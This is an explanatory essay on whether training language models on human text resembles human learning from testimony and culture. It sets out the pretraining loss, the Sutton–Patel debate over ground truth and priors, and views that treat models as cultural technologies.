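# Human learning from testimony and culture as an analogy for training language models on text

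## What pretraining, testimony and cultural learning are

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, most of it written by people. Some researchers compare pretraining to how people learn from testimony (what others say or write) and from the practices of the culture they grow up in. Others think the comparison fails. They hold that people can rely on what they hear only because someone can test it against the world, and that predicting text involves no such test.

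A person who knows their own date of birth, the shape of the Earth and the capital of France has probably checked none of these in person. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, puts the round Earth and one's own birthday among the beliefs that people owe to the word of others, and adds that science does not remove this dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that many people have never seen a baby born, and that few have examined the circulation of the blood. Augustine had already remarked in the *Confessions*, in a passage that Biola University quotes, that he could not have known who his parents were without believing what he had heard.

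A language model can also give Einstein's birthday, the shape of the Earth and the capital of France, all of which it got from text. Whether the model is in a similar position to the person depends partly on what pretraining does.

### How pretraining works

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives the beginning of a passage and calculates each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a simplified example with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

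The actual passage goes on with "all". The model's penalty at this position, its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next: −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the passage gone on with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Over a whole passage the losses add up to

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the tokens before it are the context. Engineers usually report the average per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate": look up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", do the same for the other tokens, take negative logs and average.

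The training program next works out whether a small increase in each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program then repeats the procedure on more text. Jurafsky and Martin compare this procedure to a parlour game devised by Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text word by word and hears the right word after each wrong guess.

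The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook explains that the program discards the model's prediction at each position and supplies the real text before the model predicts the next token. A bad prediction changes the weights but not the text the model receives next.

The result is a base model, which has learned both facts and stereotypes through the same procedure. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model can learn arithmetic by completing "The square root of 4 is" with "2", literary history by completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf", and a stereotype about professors by completing "The professor said that" with "he".

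Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and reason through problems. The model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training makes that knowledge accessible. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other methods as mostly making use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

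### What the loss rewards

Suppose that a corpus contains 100 passages beginning "The capital of Australia is", and that the writers continue with either "Canberra", which is right, or "Sydney", which is wrong. (Treat each name as one token.) If a fraction p of the writers put "Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" the probability q, the average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

| Probability the model gives "Canberra" | Average loss if 70 of 100 writers put "Canberra" | Average loss if only 30 do |
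|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 3.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest where q equals p. The best prediction is therefore 0.70 for whichever city 70 writers name, whether that is Canberra, the correct answer, or Sydney. If 70 name Sydney, a model that put 0.99 on Canberra would have a much higher loss than one that put 0.70 on Sydney, because no term in the formula depends on which city is the capital. The loss of 0.61 that remains at the optimum measures the writers' disagreement, and no model can get below it without some further clue in the context.

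*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best possible base model under the pretraining objective is the one whose probabilities match the distribution of its training text. The paper therefore lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false output, since a model can reproduce the errors in the text it was trained on.

However, the context often contains further clues. The model conditions on everything earlier in the passage, so it should match how often writers of *that kind* of passage give each answer. If atlases nearly always put "Canberra" and holiday forums often put "Sydney", a model that can distinguish atlases from forums will have the lowest loss. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) isolates this effect in a toy world. Each training example contains two statements, and either both are true or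 both are random. A model that infers from the first statement which case it is in can predict the second one better. When the range of possible answers is very large and half of the examples are truthful, this lowers the loss by one bit per example. Keeping track of what is true can therefore lower the loss, provided that truthful writers tend to stay truthful. The model won't necessarily favour the truth, though, because the best prediction for a passage that reads like the work of a confused writer is still a confused continuation.

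It also matters whether the errors are consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, the largest model, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59.0%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. The models were tiny and the text was artificial, but the result fits the Australian example, where most people who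 get the capital wrong make the same mistake.

Matching frequencies is also only an ideal, which a model can approach where text is plentiful. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce some errors even if its corpus contained none, because many facts follow no pattern and appear rarely. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect the base model to produce false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. They asked one leading open model three times for Kalai's own birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Of the facts in the opening example, a model can therefore learn the capital of France more reliably than a person's birthday, because writers name the capital constantly but mention most people's birthdays once or never. People don't have this difficulty with their own birthdays, because they learn the date from somebody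 who was there.

### Testimony, cultural learning and reinforcement learning

In the broad sense that suits this comparison, testimony is any spoken or written report from which someone may learn a fact. The encyclopedia article *Testimony* includes lectures, broadcasts and newspapers as well as face-to-face telling. Some philosophers define it more strictly. C. A. J. Coady's definition, as described in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, requires speakers to be competent to speak truly on the matter and to address people who need evidence about it. Much of a model's training text would not meet these requirements, and hardly any of it is addressed to a model. For Jennifer Lackey, a report can count as testimony for the hearer whatever the speaker intended, as long as the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information. This includes overheard remarks and private diaries, but does not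 settle whether a model in pretraining takes anything to convey information. Philosophers also disagree about the separate question of when a hearer is entitled to believe a report.

Cultural learning means acquiring beliefs or skills from other people by being told, being taught or copying. It covers more than testimony, since an apprentice can learn a grip or a recipe by watching someone who never asserts anything. People also learn words this way. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, give the example of number words: very few people could invent a system for naming exact quantities, but anyone who learns a language that has one learns it as part of the language.

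Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people improve over generations beyond what any one of them could have invented. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to processing the meat so that it does not poison anyone, and nobody could reason them all out alone. Young hunters copy their elders, some make small changes, and the method slowly improves.

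Reinforcement learning is learning by acting, seeing what follows and adjusting behaviour to gain more reward. Sutton, who helped found the field, describes it in the same interview as an unending stream of sensation, action and reward. Developers also use it on language models after pretraining. In the last of the four training stages that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the model attempts mathematical, logical or legal puzzles with a clear right answer and is rewarded for solving them. A finished chatbot has therefore learned in more than one way, and the comparison with testimony applies most directly to the base model.

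### Three senses of "ground truth"

Ground truth is whatever ultimately determines whether a prediction or claim was right. The phrase has three meanings in arguments about language models. The example of a web page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia shows how they differ.

- The actual next token. On this page it is "Sydney", and a model that predicted "Canberra" made an error. *Large Language Models* uses "correct answer" in exactly this way, for the next word in the corpus.
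- The truth of the claim. Here the answer is Canberra, whatever the page has on it.
- The result of the learner's own action. A traveller who believes the page and goes to Sydney to watch the federal parliament will find only the state one.

Pretraining scores a model's predictions only against the next token in the text. The truth of a claim affects the loss indirectly, through its influence on what people write, and that influence may vary in strength by subject. The results of the model's own actions do not affect the loss. An engineer who calls pretraining rich in ground truth and a critic who finds none in it, as Sutton does, can therefore both be right, because the engineer means the next token and the critic means the consequences of acting.

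Consequences can also favor false claims. When developers train a model on human preferences, they reward the responses that people chose, and people may choose a pleasing falsehood. Human learners don't always have consequences to learn from, either. For example, people can't discover their date of birth by acting and observing the result. They can compare a certificate with their mother's memory, but both are testimony.

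### A child and a base model

One obvious difference between a child and a base model is the amount of language each learns from. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day over eighty years would read about 4 billion words, and would need thousands of such lifetimes to match the model. Children learn language well from far less. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that children must learn 7 to 10 words a day to reach an adult vocabulary by age twenty, and cite research suggesting that they pick up most of these words incidentally while reading.

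A child also sees, hears, touches and tastes, while a base model has only text unless its developers add images or sound. A child acts and sees the results, such as a fallen tower or burnt soup. Much of what it learns helps it get what it wants. Pretraining minimises a loss, and Patel and Sutton disagreed about whether predicting the next token counts as a goal. A child can also ask what a word means, and a parent can notice the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer and try another explanation. In pretraining, the only correction is the token that came next, and the model cannot ask the writer a question.

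AI researchers also disagree about whether human knowledge is the right thing to train on. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He called for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Learning from human text is a disputed case because it scales with computation but draws on what people already know.

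## The case that text passes on tested knowledge

Defenders of the comparison base their case on the fact that people also draw on what others already know. Two versions of this argument appeared in the autumn of 2025, one based on language and the other on culture. Lupyan and colleagues, who work in psychology, philosophy and cognitive science, argue that words and texts contain ideas that many minds have worked out, and that a powerful learner can recover those ideas from text. Patel argued, in the interview with Sutton and then in a reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), that people begin by copying too, and that text can give a machine a similar start.

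Combined, the two versions make an argument with five premises, which different kinds of evidence can test:

1. People get most of their knowledge and techniques from others, and nobody could work it all out again alone. Field studies and laboratory experiments on copying bear on this.
2. Most of what people inherit is sound, because somebody tested it against the world and others dropped what failed. Models of how many testers a community needs bear on this, as do histories of errors that lasted for centuries.
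3. Words and texts preserve enough of the results for a reader to pick them up. The relevant evidence is about what people write down and what they leave out, such as experiments that failed.
4. A powerful enough learner that predicts text recovers the structure behind the words as well as the wording. Research on what people born blind know about colour bears on this, as do studies of language models' internal representations.
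5. What the learner recovers is a good starting point for learning from results. Experiments that apply reinforcement learning to base models test this directly.

If all five are true, pretraining does for a model much of what growing up in a culture does for a person. Lupyan and Patel say least about testing. Lupyan and colleagues describe vocabularies as the repeated output of many minds, and Patel says that "culture as a whole" worked out how to hunt seals. Neither explains how a community discards what doesn't work.

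### Words as ready-made abstractions

Lupyan and colleagues begin with three surprises. Neural networks learned language from text without any built-in machinery for it. They also picked up abilities that many researchers had considered prerequisites for learning a language, such as inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words. And they became useful for tasks as different as editing and medical diagnosis. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) likewise writes that nobody expected a good next-word predictor to turn out to be "a real AI".

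Lupyan and colleagues think it matters that the training material was language. Words are compact and are the product of many people's work. Their main example is number words. The word "seven" lets a speaker remember and compare an exact quantity without picturing seven objects. People without number words struggle with exact quantities even when they live among people who count. Every vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, which are much easier to learn than to reinvent.

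Lupyan and colleagues argue that a model can predict recipes, confessions and scientific findings well only by modelling whatever produced the text. Take a sentence that begins "The custard curdled because the cook had". A model could memorise some sentences of this kind, but there are far too many to memorise them all, so encoding something equivalent to the fact that overheated eggs set will lower its loss. They say the model recovers "the world through human eyes" in this way. They cite studies in which models learned perceptual relationships, and also causal links that researchers had thought nobody could learn by passive observation.

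Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, explains why text might be better for this than video. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes up about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and the make of the lock, but someone who only needs to know that the bicycle is gone has to separate that fact from everything else. Language already leaves out the other details, so there are far fewer possible continuations to choose between. It can also describe almost anything, unlike chess notation, which is compact but limited to chess.

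Rothschild supports this by arguing that AI systems trained extensively on language can reason across many subjects, while those trained without it cannot. A video predictor that reasoned well about causes, numbers and people's intentions without any language training would refute the claim. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, because text differs from video in content as well as format. Writers state conclusions that a camera can't record. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that networks trained without language could match the intelligence of animals but would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about people's thoughts.

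Clatterbuck (2023), in *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, finds this view as far back as David Hume, who held that the mind works by associating ideas. Critics of such theories object that association alone cannot produce structured thought. Clatterbuck reads Hume as replying that public language supplies the structure, and uses the same reply to defend neural networks as models of the human mind.

AI researchers who share the general view tend to add that text leaves a lot out. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says languages record "a small, but important, fraction of our world models". *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats text as a lossy trace of events in the world, and concludes that language models store much knowledge but lack a "physics engine" to run it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives a somewhat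 more hopeful account, pointing out that ordinary text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. It also cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, as evidence that a sequence predictor can form an internal representation of the world behind the sequence.

*From Word to World* (2025) provides some direct evidence on how well language models learn the consequences of actions. It tested models in text environments, where they had to predict what would happen after each action. The models could simulate these environments well enough to help other systems learn, but their success depended on the complexity of the environment and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. Because the models had records of interaction to learn from, the result is better evidence of what a text predictor can learn than of what it learns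 from ordinary pretraining.

A model can also recover the structure behind a text without recovering the truth, because errors can have structure too. Krestnikov trained larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, on problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern the models could learn, the share of probability on the right answer fell from about 5 percentage points above an even split to about 7 below it. A stronger learner may therefore absorb a consistent mistake more thoroughly, so the argument depends on its premise that most of what people pass on is sound.

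### Whether thought depends on language

Lupyan and colleagues also claim that language changes how people think. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues disagree. They found that hearing or reading sentences activates a network of brain regions, and that tasks involving numbers, actions or other people's beliefs do not activate it. They conclude that language is for communicating thoughts, and that thinking does not depend on it.

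Lupyan and colleagues reply that skills become specialised with practice, so two abilities can occupy separate regions of an adult brain even if one helped to build the other. Vision is separate from language, for example, yet hearing a word can let people see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them.

They offer several kinds of evidence that language shapes thought:

- Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others believe.
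- Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some supposedly non-verbal reasoning tests, and have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. They can still understand other people's beliefs, so language may be needed to develop this ability but not to use it.
- In experiments, people learn a category more easily if it has a name or if its parts are easy to name. They have more trouble learning rules when a task interferes with their use of language.

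The experiments are the most convincing of these, because the other cases don't isolate the effect of language. A deaf child without a sign language also misses a great deal of conversation and teaching, and a stroke can damage more than language.

The analogy could hold even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right. They call language "a powerful tool for the transmission of cultural knowledge", in a passage that Rothschild quotes, and this is close to what the analogy requires of text. Their view challenges only the further idea that learning from text teaches a system to reason. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) made this objection about the models of its day. It found their grammar nearly human but their ability to use language in real situations patchy. Lupyan and colleagues accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms for grammar and for diagnosing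 patients, but reply that its ability to diagnose still depends on language.

Rothschild is more cautious about drawing conclusions about people from models. Exposure to a lot of text can give a model broad reasoning abilities, but people start with more innate structure, encounter far less language and learn about objects and causes partly without words. Rothschild also notes that a model, like a child, learns a language and a lot of information about the world together. The model's success therefore cannot show whether the language or the information was responsible.

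### Copying first and testing afterwards

Patel's argument depends less on the nature of words. Nobody alive invented the language they speak or the legal system they live under, and thousands or even millions of people helped build any field of knowledge. A novice Arctic seal hunter has to start by copying others, because one who tried to work out alone how to process the meat might be poisoned. When Patel described Henrich's account of the hunters, Sutton accepted it but considered such imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error.

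In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the argument to institutions. A Sumerian scribe could run a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy. They borrow the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for knowledge that accumulates without anyone needing to reconstruct the whole, and describe language models as this ratchet "made computationally active".

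Simulations suggest that inherited ideas can also speed up discovery. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) compared simulated populations with and without semantic knowledge. This knowledge added about as many discoveries as copying successful individuals did, and agents that had both soon outnumbered those that could only copy. But the agents then tried things out, so the result supports Patel's picture of inheritance followed by experience better than it supports learning from text alone.

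Patel also denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are fundamentally different. In Patel's description, pretraining is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long: the model guesses a token and receives a reward according to how well it predicted the real one. A short calculation shows how far this is right. Suppose that the model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the real token y and 0 if it does not. Its expected reward is p(y), the probability it gave to y. Reinforcement learning changes each weight w so as to raise p(y), while pretraining changes it so as to raise log p(y). The two are related by

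∂p(y)/∂w = p(y) · ∂log p(y)/∂w.

For a single guess, both methods therefore push every weight in the same direction and differ only in strength. If the model gave the real token a probability of 0.44, the push from the reward is 0.44 times as strong. If it gave the token a probability of one in a million, the push is a millionth as strong, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Over many passages, the two methods lead to different results. If 70 of 100 writers name Sydney as Australia's capital, pretraining favours giving Sydney a probability of 0.70, while the reward favours naming Sydney every time. Neither method leads the model to the correct answer, Canberra. Patel describes a continuity in the method of learning, which leaves open what the reward measures. Patel agrees that matching human text is not a test against ground truth, but thinks it matters more whether imitation helps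 a model learn from such tests later.

The calculation also shows why a starting point matters, since a system that learns by results cannot learn until it sometimes succeeds. An untrained model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10⁴⁷⁰ of producing a particular 100-token solution to a problem. Even if many solutions were acceptable, it would practically never find one. A base model that solves the problem once in every 50 attempts will get about four rewards in 200 attempts, and training can build on those. Patel points to models that were trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning, and that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel says nobody knows how to train a model to do this from scratch.

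This makes Patel's claim weaker than that of Lupyan and colleagues, and easier to defend. A starting point can contain many errors and still be useful if later tests can correct them. The argument is therefore strongest for subjects where developers can check results, such as mathematics and programming, and weaker where nobody tests the model's answers after pretraining.

### Fossil fuel, Go and aeroplanes

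Patel borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuel. Human text, like coal, is in limited supply. But an economy that ran on water wheels in 1800 could not have gone straight to solar panels without a cheap and plentiful fuel in between. Patel argues that human text can likewise be essential for building the first very capable systems, even if later ones do without it.

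Go offers a small-scale precedent. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved further, while AlphaZero started without them, and both played better than any person. AlphaZero was the stronger player, but by Patel's account it also used much more computing power. Patel thinks a general method of learning from scratch will probably overtake systems that start from human data. He agrees with Sutton on that, but they disagree about whether human text is a useful step along the way. Unlike seal hunting, Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won.

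Patel concedes that people do not literally predict the next token when they learn from their culture. They do not spend their lives collecting a well-defined numerical reward either, so neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning describes them exactly. Patel suggests that pretraining may be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds. A plane doesn't flap its wings, but it flies because they produce lift, as a bird's do. The comparison rules out the objection that pretraining must fail because people learn differently, but it does not show that pretraining succeeds. Engineers could verify that planes fly by watching them, and experiments must also settle whether models acquire knowledge from text in a comparable sense.

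One large difference, which Patel himself has pointed out, is that a young hunter copies the method and then adjusts it on every hunt, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be taught this task. Patel answered that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a human worker picks up such differences on the job without a new training programme for each.

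## The case that human text contains no ground truth

Sutton, like Patel, thinks a model should keep learning after its release, but he also objects to what it learns before then. In their September 2025 interview, he argued that a model of text can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what happens to the cup, while a model that predicts a story about a falling cup learns how people write about it. Patel thought a language model had to build a model of the world to imitate so much text. Sutton replied that the writers have a model of the world, and that the language model only mimics them.

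This argument relies on an account of knowledge taken from reinforcement learning. An agent's knowledge consists of claims about its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, such as what will happen if it does something or which events follow which. The agent can therefore test its knowledge against the stream and keep correcting it. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton, in a lecture in Shanghai in July 2026, said a model of the world should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" An agent can learn from text how other people liked similar jobs, but it has to take the job to find out whether its own prediction was right.

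Sutton (2001) held a version of this view long before large language models existed. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton proposed that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. Sutton was criticizing hand-built databases with entries such as "Birds have wings". These systems couldn't check their entries, so people had to find the mistakes, and Sutton concluded that such a system could never outgrow what people could monitor and understand. Language models have refuted the prediction about size, since they learned from trillions of words that nobody checked. The point about maintenance has held up better, because people still have to correct a model's errors by retraining it.

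In another Shanghai lecture that month, Sutton applied the same principle to language models. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports him saying that they lack goals and rewards and cannot check for themselves whether information is true. This is correct for a base model, which has only the text it is given. A finished system with tools can check some claims against the world, for example by running a program and seeing whether it crashes. Looking up Australia's capital on a second website, however, only compares one report with another.

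Sutton makes an exception for systems that can test their output. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes a speech in which he criticised models that generate text or images without evaluating them. He said the programming system Claude Code and the mathematical system AlphaProof were capable of true discovery, because running a program shows whether it fails and a proof checker shows whether a formal proof is valid.

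### Whether a prior needs a truth to be about

Patel's main claim was that pretraining gives a model a good prior, meaning a set of initial beliefs that experience can then correct. Sutton denied that it could be a prior at all. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, or about the right thing to do.
2. A belief can only be prior knowledge if something can later show the learner whether it was right.
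3. Nothing in the language-model setup defines the right thing to say. Pretraining rewards a match with what people wrote, and the model has no goal that its words could help or hinder.
4. Pretraining therefore doesn't give a model prior knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and on what "later" covers. If the test must come from pretraining, the conclusion follows, but the premise is too strict. Someone who reads a book of chess openings gains useful beliefs before trying any of them in a game. Sutton allows people to give a reinforcement learner prior knowledge because its reward will show whether they were right. If "later" includes any training or experience after pretraining, a base model also meets the condition when developers go on to train it on results.

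The earlier example of Australia's capital shows what is right in Sutton's argument. A probability of 0.70 for "Sydney" was an accurate estimate of what 70 of 100 writers put, and the location of the parliament cannot make it wrong. Suppose that an agent takes the number as its probability that the federal parliament is in Sydney, and goes there to look. It finds no federal parliament. If a search of this kind would miss a parliament that was there 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

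(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 1) ≈ 0.10.

The number was a fact about writers, but the agent made it a prior about the world by using it to predict what it would find. It was a bad prior, and one trip corrected most of the error. An agent that never travels, or that can't change its beliefs when it does, would have stayed at 0.70. Sutton's argument therefore shows that text prediction needs an outside test, but it doesn't rule out starting with text prediction.

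His second objection to starting there is historical. He told Patel that researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge and then add methods that scale, but that in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and others overtake them. This is a generalisation about how researchers behave, and there are counterexamples. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton answered that it is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

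### Surprise at the next token

Patel also objected that pretraining does test a language model's predictions, since each surprising token changes the weights. Sutton answered that the next token shows what the model should have produced, not how the world responds to what it produces.

This answer works if knowledge is only about the results of one's own actions, but Sutton's definition is broader. It includes knowing which events follow which, and he lists prediction among the basic ways animals learn. A squirrel can learn to expect thunder after lightning without influencing either. If the squirrel has learned something about its stream of experience, a base model has likewise learned something about a stream of text.

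A better reply is Sutton's remark that a language model learns from something that will never be available during its normal life. The squirrel will see more storms, and each one can correct it. A released model gets questions from users, but no text showing what it should have answered. Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply if asked to. Sutton responded that the model will not change if the user then says something else. Patel also observed that models can abandon a failing method halfway through a mathematical problem, but such changes within a conversation leave the weights as they were.

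In some texts, what the writer says depends almost entirely on what happened. A ship's officer who keeps a temperature log copies each number from a thermometer, so a model can predict the next entry well only by predicting the temperature. The results section of a scientific paper often reports something the researchers didn't know before they ran the experiment. The training loss on such texts comes close to testing the model's predictions against the world, although somebody else took the measurements. In most other writing, the writer's beliefs and habits have more influence on the next word.

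### Infants, squirrels and school

Sutton also made several claims about how people learn. The argument about priors does not depend on them, but they matter for the analogy, because if people hardly learn by imitation, pretraining resembles little of human learning.

- Infants learn by experiment. They wave their hands and move their eyes about, and nobody gives them examples of the movements to make.
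- School is a late exception, and a theory of learning should not be based on it.
- Supervised learning, in which a learner receives the correct output for each input, does not occur in nature. Animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and squirrels learn about their world without going to school.
- Culture is "a small thing" on top of these processes, and language is a thin layer on the surface.

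Experiments are needed to settle whether young children copy, and Sutton cited none in the interview. The claim about culture depends on what "small" means. A seal hunter learned to see, walk, grip and throw mostly by practice. The inherited method of hunting may be a small part of everything the hunter has learned, but the hunter may starve without it. Sutton seems to have meant how much people learn from culture, while Patel was thinking of how much that learning matters.

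Sutton and Patel also wanted to explain different things. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to know what enables people, unlike squirrels, to reach the moon and make semiconductors. A theory of what all animals share could be correct without explaining that.

### The position in 2026

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Javed is a former student of Sutton's, and the two want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They explained their views in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

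There, Sutton called learning from other people "extremely important". He said that prior knowledge and new knowledge should complement each other, although in AI research they have been in conflict. He described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they improved enormously by using more computation, as the lesson recommends, but rely on human text, which is finite and much smaller than the world. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

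This position is milder than the claim that text cannot provide a prior, though parts of it are old, since Sutton had already told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad. The remaining disagreement is largely about method and what happens after pretraining. Javed doesn't think developers could simply start updating an existing model with Oak Lab's algorithms. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it also learned how to learn without destroying what it already knew.

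One of the hosts objected that school is supervised learning. Sutton replied with the example of a pupil who learns that the capital of France is Paris. The pupil hears the word, but nobody supplies the muscle movements for saying it. Javed added that copying Sutton's exact movements would not work. A different mouth and vocal cords would produce a different sound, so each speaker has to find the right movements by trying.

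The example shows a real difference between a pupil and a base model. Supervised learning needs a correct answer in the same form as the learner's output. A pupil's outputs are muscle movements, but a teacher provides only sounds, so the pupil must work out how to turn the sounds into movements. A base model outputs tokens and is trained on tokens, so the text supplies exactly the output it should have produced.

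That difference concerns pronunciation, but the pupil also learned a fact, and took it on the teacher's word without testing it. Someone who can already say "Paris" can learn in a second that it is the capital of France, without learning any new movements, and someone who says it badly can still find the city on a map or buy a ticket there. The example is strong evidence that being told is not enough to learn skills such as speaking, walking and throwing, but it is not strong evidence of the same for dates, capitals and the other facts that people usually learn from testimony.

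### The writers' own experience

Another reply to Sutton is that the people who wrote the text did have streams of experience. Some of those who wrote "Canberra" had been there. Sutton seems to concede this when he describes language models as imitators of people who understand the world. He can answer that the model has the writers' conclusions but lacks the experiences it would need to correct those conclusions.

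Silver and Sutton make this case with the history of physics. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each explanation by making hypotheses and running experiments. Without such contact with the world, they conclude, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is a convincing argument that somebody has to run the experiments, but it doesn't show that every learner must. Most people who learned Newton's mechanics, including those who later helped to replace it, got it from books and teachers.

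The same paper treats some human reports as contact with reality. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an agent's actions, and one of their examples is a user who reports whether a cake was tasty. The agent hasn't tasted the cake and depends on the user's word. A cake review on a recipe website carries the same kind of information, since the reviewer also ate the cake. The difference is that the agent did not pick that recipe and cannot change the sugar and ask again. Even by Silver and Sutton's standard, then, text can contain the results of tests, but a model in pretraining cannot choose which tests people run.

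People often can't choose to check what they are told either. In Shanghai, Sutton advised young people to verify things for themselves and refuse ready-made answers, according to 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. Nobody could follow that advice for their date of birth, or for most of history and medicine. The future Sutton described to Patel has a similar difficulty. An AI might send out copies of itself to study, say, Indonesia and report back, but he warned that knowledge imported this way could corrupt the mind that took it in. An AI that repeated all of its copies' research to check it would gain nothing by sending them, so it would need a way to decide which reports to believe.

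## The case that models transmit culture without seeking truth

One way to avoid this difficulty is to leave the judging of reports to people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik a psychologist who studies how children learn, Cosma Shalizi a statistician and James Evans a sociologist. They think debates about how intelligent models are start from a mistake, and that a large model belongs with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people have found out.

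In their example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a job application. The applicant is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters went into the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this account, the applicant learns from testimony, and the model is only the channel. Patel compares the model to a young hunter learning from elders, but Farrell and colleagues would compare it to a library that the hunter could consult.

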